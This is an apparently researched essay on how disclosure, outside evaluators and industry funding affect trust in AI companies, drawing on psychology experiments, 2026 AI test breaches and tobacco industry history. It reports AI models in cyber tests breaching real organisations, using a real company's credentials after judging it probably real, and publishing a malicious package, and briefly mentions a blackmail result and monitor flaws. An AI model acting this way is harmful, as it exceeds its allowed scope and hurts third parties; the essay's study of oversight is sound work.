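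## Is it better to report a failure than to be found out?

It is usually better to report a failure if it is going to come out anyway. In most experiments, people think better of someone who reveals his own wrongdoing, which psychologists call stealing thunder, than of someone whom others expose. But a company with a hidden failure can say nothing and hope that nobody notices, and the experiments give much less support for confessing when silence might work. Most of them involve mock trials, invented scandals and consumer brands, and none involves an AI safety incident.

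### From the courtroom to the company

In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic on students acting as jurors. They had 257 students read or hear one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it first. A further 148 students heard a negligence case with damaging evidence about a witness. In both trials, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first.

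One analysis suggested that the side that disclosed damaging facts about itself gained credibility. People expect others to hide such facts, so anyone who reveals them seems honest. Bad news may also seem less important when its subject volunteers it, because people give more weight to a fact that someone tried to hide. And whoever tells the story first can choose how to describe it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people see a failure as less serious when those responsible disclose it. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that disclosing damaging evidence helped the defendant even when the lawyer made no attempt to play it down, and that jurors still reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. But Lee's *Weathering the crisis* found that people thought a company's crisis was just as severe when the company had announced it. Credibility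 therefore looks like the safer explanation for why disclosure helps.

In the jury study, the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using the tactic. Lee similarly found that a company's confession worked only on people who weren't explicitly aware that it was trying to persuade them. This is a problem for AI companies, whose critics already call their warnings marketing and could easily say the same about a confession.

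The best estimate of how much self-disclosure helps comes from Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. They pooled six of their own experiments, including some with weak results, in which 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students read about a man called Brian. He was either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient. In the main experiment, students rated Brian's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself.

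Expressed as a correlation, the pooled advantage was 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise. These figures make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is. If all the groups were the same size, about 360 students heard the news from Brian and 360 from someone else. The reported t statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) was 6.97, which then implies d = 6.97 × √(2/360), or about 0.5. That is a medium-sized effect, although Brian still scored below the midpoint of the scale after confessing.

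Students trusted Brian even more when he explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem. Early in an investigation, a company could likewise explain how it found a failure, even if it doesn't yet understand what went wrong.

The results for companies are less consistent. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports three small experiments with Dutch students. In one, the students read that a drug caused headaches. When the drug's maker had announced this, 20 of 34 students ordered a free health CD-ROM from the company, compared with 4 of 31 when an outside agency had announced it. In the other two, disclosing a problem themselves protected trust only for companies that already had a poor reputation.

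That would be good news for AI companies, but other researchers have found different limits on when confession helps. In Lee's study, it worked better on people who were attached to the brand. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, found that confession helped a company that had done something immoral but not one with a harmful product. But *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) reports that confession worked better than exposure when the product was harmful. These last two experiments had about 45 and 34 people in each group (180 and 273 in total). With groups that small, such differences often arise by chance.

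It's also unclear which kind of crisis an AI break-in is. An open internet connection in a test environment is a technical failure, but people may think that running the test at all was reckless.

Reporting a failure may also build less trust when the failure is a surprise. In *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust*, a study of food brands, people trusted a brand more when it volunteered a product's flaw than when it promoted itself, but the gain was smaller when the flaw was unexpected. Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* and concluded that disclosing a crisis first may not work equally well in all cultures.

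### Confessing to the use of AI

The experiments closest to AI disclosure concern organisations and people who use AI in their work. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and strep throat. Some people saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited each post. Others saw a label denying the use of AI, or no label. A final group saw the posts without labels, then were told that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such posts and choosing not to say so. The researchers had no reason to think AI had made any of these ordinary CDC posts.

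| When people learned about the AI | Credibility of the posts (out of 7) | Trustworthiness of the CDC (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| From a label on the post | Fell by 0.18 | No detectable change (−0.01) |
| Afterwards, from news reports | Rated before the news | Fell by 0.51 |

The label lowered the posts' credibility by about 0.2 standard deviations, and being found out lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by about 0.36. Admitting the use of AI therefore reduced trust in the message rather than in the institution. The CDC didn't seem clearly more transparent with the label than without it.

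Long and colleagues also write that people who saw an AI label learned 17% less from the posts. They probably misread their own model, in which the odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower. People got 79% of the questions right on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%.

The fall in trust after exposure may also be larger than exposure alone would cause, because the news reports said that the CDC had decided to hide its use of AI. An organisation that hadn't noticed its own failure might lose less trust when it was found out.

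*The transparency dilemma* reports experiments on AI use at work in which people who were found out were likewise trusted less than those who admitted using AI. Those who kept quiet and weren't caught were trusted most.

Neither study involves a safety incident. Using AI to write a health post is legal and harms nobody, unlike a break-in. People might be much angrier about a hidden break-in than a hidden writing tool, which would make confession more valuable. Or the break-in itself might alarm them so much that they hardly care who reported it.

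### Four disclosures in 2026

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, four AI companies had breaches to explain, and the news came out in different ways.

| Company | Date | How the news came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic searched its own test records and announced that its models had breached three organisations |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta disclosed a breach |
| Google | September | Google confirmed its breaches after a press report |
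| OpenAI | 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government that its agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June |

Anthropic's case is the closest to a textbook example of stealing thunder. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it contacted the organisations, two of which had noticed nothing.

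Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research showing that people give a confession more credit when nobody else was likely to discover the wrongdoing. By that standard, Anthropic deserved a fair amount of credit. But OpenAI had just made a similar admission, so outsiders had an obvious reason to ask whether its competitors had the same problem.

Anthropic said that its testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests, had left the connection open. Some of the details were unflattering. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model continued after concluding that the company was probably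 real. In a separate test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic supplied most of the facts in the early coverage, but reporters chose their own words. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF* (2026) stayed close to the company's account ("CTF" is capture the flag, a hacking exercise to find hidden data). Reuters and ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used "hacked". Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, used "escaped", although Anthropic had said that Claude never deliberately tried to escape. The models got out of the test environment through a connection that people had left open.

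All four headlines at least made clear that the news came from Anthropic, which readers need to know before they can give the company credit for disclosing it. The trade press also asked harder questions. In *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Alspach (2026) wrote that the incidents raised further doubts about whether AI companies isolate their tests well enough. Anthropic still faced this criticism after reporting the incidents itself, as it should have.

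OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to report what it had found. It learned of the Medicare access in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later, while Anthropic contacted the organisations within four days of finding the first evidence. But Anthropic had taken longer to notice. Its earliest breach was in April, and it found out nearly three months or more later, compared with between one and three months for OpenAI.

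Ranking the four companies by how much trust they lost would not show whether candour made the difference, because their cases also differed in other ways. A government health insurance portal is a more alarming target than an unnamed business. Google's confirmation came after a summer of similar news, when people may have been angrier or more used to it. The companies also started with different reputations. If Google lost more trust than Anthropic, any of these differences could explain it.

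The polls on individual AI leaders don't help answer this question. The May poll of registered voters came before all four disclosures, and the young adults in the CNBC poll judged whether each leader would act responsibly on AI, not how his company had handled a failure. To separate the effect of a breach from the effect of admitting it, an experimenter would have to describe the same breach to everyone and change only who revealed it.

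The four cases also leave out every failure that stayed secret, which is the outcome a company hopes for when it keeps quiet.

### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose that reporting a failure lowers public trust in a company by 5 points and being found out lowers it by 8. (Both numbers are invented.) A company that keeps quiet loses the 8 points only if someone finds out, so reporting protects its reputation better only when the chance of exposure is above 5/8, or 62.5%. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so the real chance may often be lower than that.

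The same calculation for the CDC experiment gives a threshold of about 2% (0.01/0.51), because confessing barely reduced trust in the agency. A company that has broken into someone else's computers shouldn't expect to lose so little trust by confessing.

*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* compares confession with silence directly. In the experiment, people decided whether to trust a partner with money after a chance to learn how generously that partner had behaved in an earlier game. Partners who admitted having been mean earned no more trust than those who revealed nothing. Claeys (2017), in *Better safe than sorry*, argues that organisations should never hesitate to steal thunder. That is good advice for a company that expects exposure, but "never" is too strong if the aim is only to protect its reputation. When exposure is unlikely, the better reason to confess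 is that the victims need to know.

Claeys notes that companies hesitate to disclose failures because they fear attracting attention or being sued. The Institute for Public Relations' *Cognitive dissonance* adds that even companies that planned to disclose quickly often issue denials or partial information once a crisis arrives, because they give more weight to an immediate loss than to a later one.

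A candid company can also look worse than a silent competitor that has had more failures. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, describes this problem in risk disclosure generally. So few companies disclose that outsiders can't tell a silent company that manages its risks well from one that doesn't manage them at all. Companies that do disclose get little credit and may attract criticism.

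*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that the company sharing an incident bears the downsides, while everyone who learns from it benefits. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, for example, brought the company weeks of bad publicity. It also prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own breaches, so two organisations learned about intrusions they had missed.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggests letting companies report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until reporting becomes compulsory. That would protect companies from the penalty for disclosing a failure, and other developers could still learn from it. But the public couldn't use anonymous reports to decide which company to trust.

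### What compulsory reporting would change

A legal duty to report increases the penalty for hiding a failure and being found out. If fines and public anger over the broken law take another 12 points from the company in the invented example, confessing becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 5/(8 + 12), or 25%. Compulsory reporting also reduces the stigma of reporting, because every company with a failure has to do it. It might reduce the credit for confessing too, since obeying the law shows less honesty than volunteering.

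How much self-reporting helps the public depends on who sees the reports. California's SB 53 requires them, but the state will publish only anonymised summaries. A candid company will therefore avoid some embarrassment, but readers won't be able to compare it with its competitors.

Experience with financial reporting suggests that a duty to disclose can improve safety, but that readers learn little about any one company from a warning that every company gives. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found fewer injuries at US mines after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a warning from cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed more cyber risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks whether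 or not they were particularly exposed.

Companies disclose few AI incidents under existing financial rules. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' US securities filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed nothing about that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Some companies may have described an incident in a blog post instead, as Anthropic did. Securities law bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would want to know, and an incident can badly hurt someone outside the company without mattering much to its shareholders.

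A reporting law also can't make a company report a failure it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found its breaches because it went back through 141,006 test runs, and a competitor that never looked would have had nothing to report. Unless the law also requires companies to monitor their models, the companies that search hardest will report the most failures and may look the least safe.

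## Does it matter who pays for the evidence and who checks it?

In experiments on food research, laypeople trusted a study less when a company with a stake in the result took part, and including respectable partners restored only some of that trust. A trial with psychiatrists found no such effect of company funding. None of these experiments concerned AI, where the developer often runs the tests, decides which outsiders may repeat them and sometimes pays those outsiders.

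### Kellogg's as a research partner

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, told 526 Americans about a proposed study of whether small amounts of trans fats are bad for health. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the CDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the 15 possible combinations, from a single organisation to all four. Participants then rated the partnership's fairness on a seven-point scale, judging, for example, whether it would use the best evidence or hide awkward findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, concerned genetically modified grain and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration.

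| Partner added | Change in perceived fairness, trans fats | Change in perceived fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

Adding the nonprofit offset 45% of the damage from Kellogg's in the first experiment (0.41/0.92) and 37% in the second. When all four organisations took part in the trans fat study, fairness averaged 4.56, compared with 3.64 for Kellogg's alone and 5.48 for Purdue and the nonprofit without Kellogg's. People who thought a partnership was unfair were also less willing to change their diet based on its results or to share them.

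One of the seven fairness questions asked whether the partners would slant their research to favour industry, which makes a worse score likely for any partnership that includes a company. But the researchers had also picked a company that students in a pre-test liked better than similar ones, an advantage AI companies wouldn't have.

In the third experiment, 222 people read about the trans fat study and wrote what they thought of the partnership. When the partnership included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and 30% thought the other partners might restrain it. They seemed to trust Purdue more than the nonprofit to do this, although only the nonprofit had clearly raised the ratings in the first two experiments.

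### Why psychiatrists reacted differently

For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues asked Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic drug. Some saw a note that a drug company had funded the trial and that its second author was a consultant for the company. On a ten-point scale, credibility averaged 4.64 with the note and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's result mattered much more. Credibility averaged 5.10 when the new drug worked no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it worked better.

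The sample of 393 was large enough to rule out an effect like the one from Kellogg's. The confidence interval allows for a loss of at most 0.47 points, about 5% of the length of the scale, whereas adding Kellogg's lowered fairness by 12% to 15% of its scale. (Fairness and credibility aren't quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough.)

The psychiatrists agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results; their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. But they could also judge a description of the trial's methods, which included some deliberate weaknesses, such as a follow-up of only four weeks. The American participants knew little about the proposed study except who would run it.

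The designs also differed in how much attention they drew to the sponsor. Besley and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly identify the partners. Tijdink and colleagues excluded only two people, for failing a check on careless answering, so some psychiatrists may have overlooked the note. Others may have assumed that a company had paid for a trial of a new drug even if the summary didn't say so.

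Expertise is probably not the whole explanation, because Besley and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study in which doctors rated research lower when industry funding was disclosed. Psychiatrists' own ties to industry may matter too. In the Dutch trial, the 14 who had recently received money from a drug company gave credibility ratings 1.27 points higher than the others did, though this is weak evidence because the group was so small.

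It is reasonable to discount company-funded research somewhat. Tijdink and colleagues point to firm evidence that industry-sponsored trials report positive results more often, and that companies leave some negative results unpublished. Readers of a system card already know which company wrote it, so a funding note would add nothing. But most of them can't judge the tests the way a psychiatrist judges a drug trial, so they may have little to rely on except the names of any outside evaluators.

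### What the developer controls

Scientists can buy food and test it without Kellogg's permission, but only the developer has an AI model before release, so it can stop outsiders from testing it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, argue that outside scrutiny is independent only if the developer gives up some control over four decisions: who does the work and how they get paid, what they examine and by what methods, what access they have, and what happens to the results. A developer that keeps full control over access can block the scrutiny even if it gives up control over the other three.

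Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have kept most of this control. They add that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other socially and think alike about AI risk, which could make evaluators less critical even if no money changes hands. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations in AI evaluation and would benefit from the larger, better-funded field they recommend. Rumman Chowdhury also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

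METR is a nonprofit, but it depends on developers for access. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post that reported the results (METR, 2026). CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a later exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued computers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to say where it had.

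Depending on developers for access can also affect what evaluators write. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that a fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions. OpenAI did extend the researchers' visit from the planned two days to six after they pointed out gaps in the data.

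The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, whose predecessor started with £100 million, so the institute doesn't need developers' money. But it still relies on developers for early access to models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to the British and American institutes and to private evaluators.

The British institute has also been willing to criticise its own field. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the institute faulted many tests of whether models secretly misbehave for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. That is encouraging, but criticising a method is easier than publishing a damaging result about a company's unreleased model.

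Commercial evaluators can have more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

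Nonprofits avoid some of these conflicts but have to find money elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for the evaluators' work, since they need a way to support themselves.

### Would a certificate raise trust?

Companies hope that outside checks will make people trust them more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust in its evaluations and safeguards among the aims of outside testing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification on similar grounds, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These figures show distrust, but they don't show whether certification would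 reduce it.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI systems. A label from an unbiased third party was the most popular idea, though some interviewees also wanted to see the certification rules so they could check them. One doubted whether he could rely on a label about something so specific. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends trust marks because consumers find them easy to understand, but warns that people may not believe that a system with a mark behaves more responsibly than one without.

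None of this work randomly assigned people to see a certified or an uncertified system, and none of it concerned safety claims about frontier models. An experiment could show everyone the same system card for a frontier model and randomly vary only who is named as the evaluator, whether the company alone, METR, a government institute or a paid consultancy.

The Kellogg's experiments suggest, as a rough guess, that an independent nonprofit would probably help a little and a government agency might not. Adding the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration as a research partner did not make the research seem fairer, although the CDC did make people somewhat more willing to use the results. But people may react differently to an inspector with the power to fail the company than to a research partner.

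Sargent and colleagues found in the RAND survey that people who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI were more likely to want a multinational partnership to run it and less likely to choose private firms. If the same preference applies to inspectors, a body that answers to several governments might reassure people more than one a company picked for itself.

### The promises of autumn 2026

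In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then promised the same. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the measures should give companies, customers and the public greater confidence that advanced AI operates safely.

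The accord asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. That would improve on many companies' earlier policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for internal audit and found that commitments to outside audits were often discretionary.

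However, the accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The table compares the accord and two sets of arrangements for embedded evaluators with the four decisions that Anderljung and colleagues want developers to share.

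| Decision | White House accord | OpenAI's agreements of 16 November | Anthropic's plans in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | Each company finds its own auditor | OpenAI chose four evaluators | Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it |
| Scope and methods | No set method | OpenAI and each evaluator agree a scope | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods |
| Access | Not specified | Selected models, records and staff, for a limited time | Like an employee's, with details unsettled |
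| Results | Go to a board committee | Evaluators publish some findings; OpenAI can have confidential details removed | Anthropic may approve reports by evaluators new to it |

Publication has caused the most trouble. Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies have a legitimate worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor, but the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones an outsider needs to judge how risky a model is.

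OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are more specific. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do after their summer pilot. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

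The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), a smaller task than it had proposed. Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests and can't tell the public about results for models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and thezvi reasonably concludes that they will have far less access than an employee.

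Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

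State laws may eventually take some of these decisions away from companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that from 2028 will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. California's new law, SB 813, sets up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use an approved evaluator.

### Trust without safety

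A weak audit could be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a company whose safety hasn't improved. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after its auditors failed to uncover and report fraud. The auditors weren't independent of Enron's management and had incentives not to criticise it. Investors who saw the audited accounts had more confidence in the company than it deserved.

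The Kellogg's experiments suggest that people may trust a check without much evidence that it is real. The researchers changed only the list of partners, so the name of a nonprofit was enough to raise perceived fairness. Readers of official statistics couldn't tell a wide range of uncertainty from a narrow one, and they may be no better at telling a thorough audit from a superficial one. If an auditor would also have passed most unsafe models, a pass is weak evidence of safety, just as a warning from someone who often raises false alarms is weak evidence of danger.

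Companies may also want the certificate for reasons unrelated to public trust. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* holds that audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has meaningful consequences. These are conditions for when audits *should* add to trust, since an audit that nobody ever fails might still reassure people who don't know that nobody fails it.

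Despite this objection, limited evaluations by outsiders can still be worth doing. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in under restrictions that a financial auditor would probably find unacceptable, and they still corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents had attacked. Their work was useful because they published detailed findings along with the limits of their investigation. Readers would have learned almost nothing if they had been told only that OpenAI had passed an independent review.

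Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement after every evaluation that specifies what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable verdict, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. And a result should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. OpenAI may already have released another model by the time Transluce finishes its first assessment, and the result wouldn't apply to that model.

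## What is organised doubt, and does it exist for AI risk?

Organised doubt is a coordinated and funded effort to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is. It is best documented in the tobacco industry. Several scholars argue that AI companies have begun to behave in similar ways, and they have good evidence that technology companies pay for a lot of AI research and try hard to shape regulation. But tobacco companies jointly set out to discredit evidence that they privately accepted, and none of the studies below shows AI companies doing this.

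### How the tobacco companies did it

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for ordinary Americans, published "Cancer by the Carton", an article about research linking smoking to lung cancer. Demand for cigarettes soon fell for the first time since the Great Depression. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. They took advice from John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they should support science rather than shun it, and that they could use it to spread doubt.

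The next year they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to give grants to independent scientists. (In 1964 they renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research, dropping the word "industry".) But *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the companies had already accepted the findings on cancer internally.

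Paying for research was the first part of the method. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that treated smoking as dangerous and favoured research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Some of the science was good, which made the grants more useful to the companies. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

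The companies also recruited academics to speak for them. Philip Morris International secretly looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes J. J. Boddewyn, an academic who didn't disclose his ties to the industry in reports he produced in 1983 and 1986. He agreed to testify to a parliamentary committee on behalf of New Zealand's tobacco lobby for $10,000 plus business-class travel. In a 1989 journal article, he admitted he was biased, because tobacco companies had paid him as an expert witness.

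The tobacco industry also called for more evidence. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, described this tactic in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, a website on corporate influence. He wrote that for nearly 20 years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while encouraging research as the only way to settle the question. Calls for more research are hard to object to, but they become a way to stall when the people making them never say what result would be enough.

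Finally, the companies hid their involvement where they could. In 1994 RJ Reynolds created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back to fight federal regulation of tobacco. Apollonio and Bero (2007) found in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* that the company won support from the public and legislators by keeping its role secret.

The industry's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document by Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows that the document was an advertising plan. The writer wanted to add text to cigarette advertisements to answer the "anti-cigarette forces", and thought doubt was the best way to compete with what the public already believed about smoking and disease. The writer also hoped that a controversy would let the company put across "the real facts". So even the writer of that sentence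 may have thought the company was right.

It's harder to be so charitable to the company's senior executives. Addison Yeaman, its chief lawyer, wrote a memo in July 1963 that, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, shows they knew about the dangers of smoking. The public found out because someone working for one of the company's law firms stole the memo.

American sugar companies did some of this before the tobacco companies. They set up their own research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

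### Manufactured trust

A 1998 legal settlement closed three research and lobbying bodies funded by the tobacco industry, and a federal court later banned American tobacco companies from recreating them. Philip Morris International, which was not part of the American litigation, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. It called the foundation independent and pledged nearly $1 billion to it.

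*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) compares more than 700 items, including tax returns, articles, press releases and videos, with 17 strategies that companies in several industries had used to influence science. Legg, Clift and Gilmore collected the items while following the foundation for four years. They found that people funded by the foundation used some familiar tactics. These people attacked unwelcome research as "junk science", and one told a New Zealand committee that studies had not proven that smoke in cars causes disease.

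Other activities were meant to make people trust the industry. The foundation named transparency as one of its main principles and paid for children's science competitions. Its president argued that nobody should shun research simply because of who funded it. Before he took the job, he wrote that academics no longer had any excuse for being naive about tobacco companies.

The foundation was less open than it claimed to be. One of its main grantees set up several smaller organisations that presented themselves as experts on tobacco, and their websites didn't mention the foundation or Philip Morris. In 2020 a journal published nine papers on the world tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The journal didn't disclose that its editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation, and its publisher later attached a warning to all nine. The foundation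 and Philip Morris had originally agreed in writing that the foundation would be "free from influence", but in 2020 they changed the wording to "free from improper influence".

Legg and colleagues don't claim that anyone at the foundation meant to serve the industry, and they relied mainly on public documents. They also started with a list of suspicious strategies that two of them had helped to write, and they didn't apply it to an honest foundation for comparison. The undisclosed links are much better evidence than matches with this list, because some of its items could describe good research. For example, they count a survey of smokers' personal reasons for smoking as "safe" research because it left out advertising.

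An AI company could likewise use a system card to look open and scientific while withholding what matters. The Opus 4 card is hard to explain that way because it includes the blackmail result. A card that reports only good news, from tests outsiders can't repeat, gives readers less protection against being misled.

### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the first part of the tobacco method in AI. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted research grants, student fellowships and any past job, even an internship.

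Of the 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 had taken money from at least one of these companies, one had not, and 16 hadn't published enough information to tell. Abdalla and Abdalla report the share as 97%, counting only the 33 whose funding they knew. That is probably too high, because one listed grant was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a full CV. The true share could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the 16 had taken money, to 98%, if all of them had. *Smokescreen*, a magazine article (Hiscott, 2025), gives 97% as the share of all the ethics faculty, without mentioning that the figure leaves out those whose funding was unknown.

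Even 65% is a lot, but the study didn't compare the conclusions of professors who had taken money with those of professors who hadn't, so it can't show that the money changed anything. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent, since scholars know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed their documents. They think the money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to. Their best evidence about AI companies' behaviour is a leaked Google instruction telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

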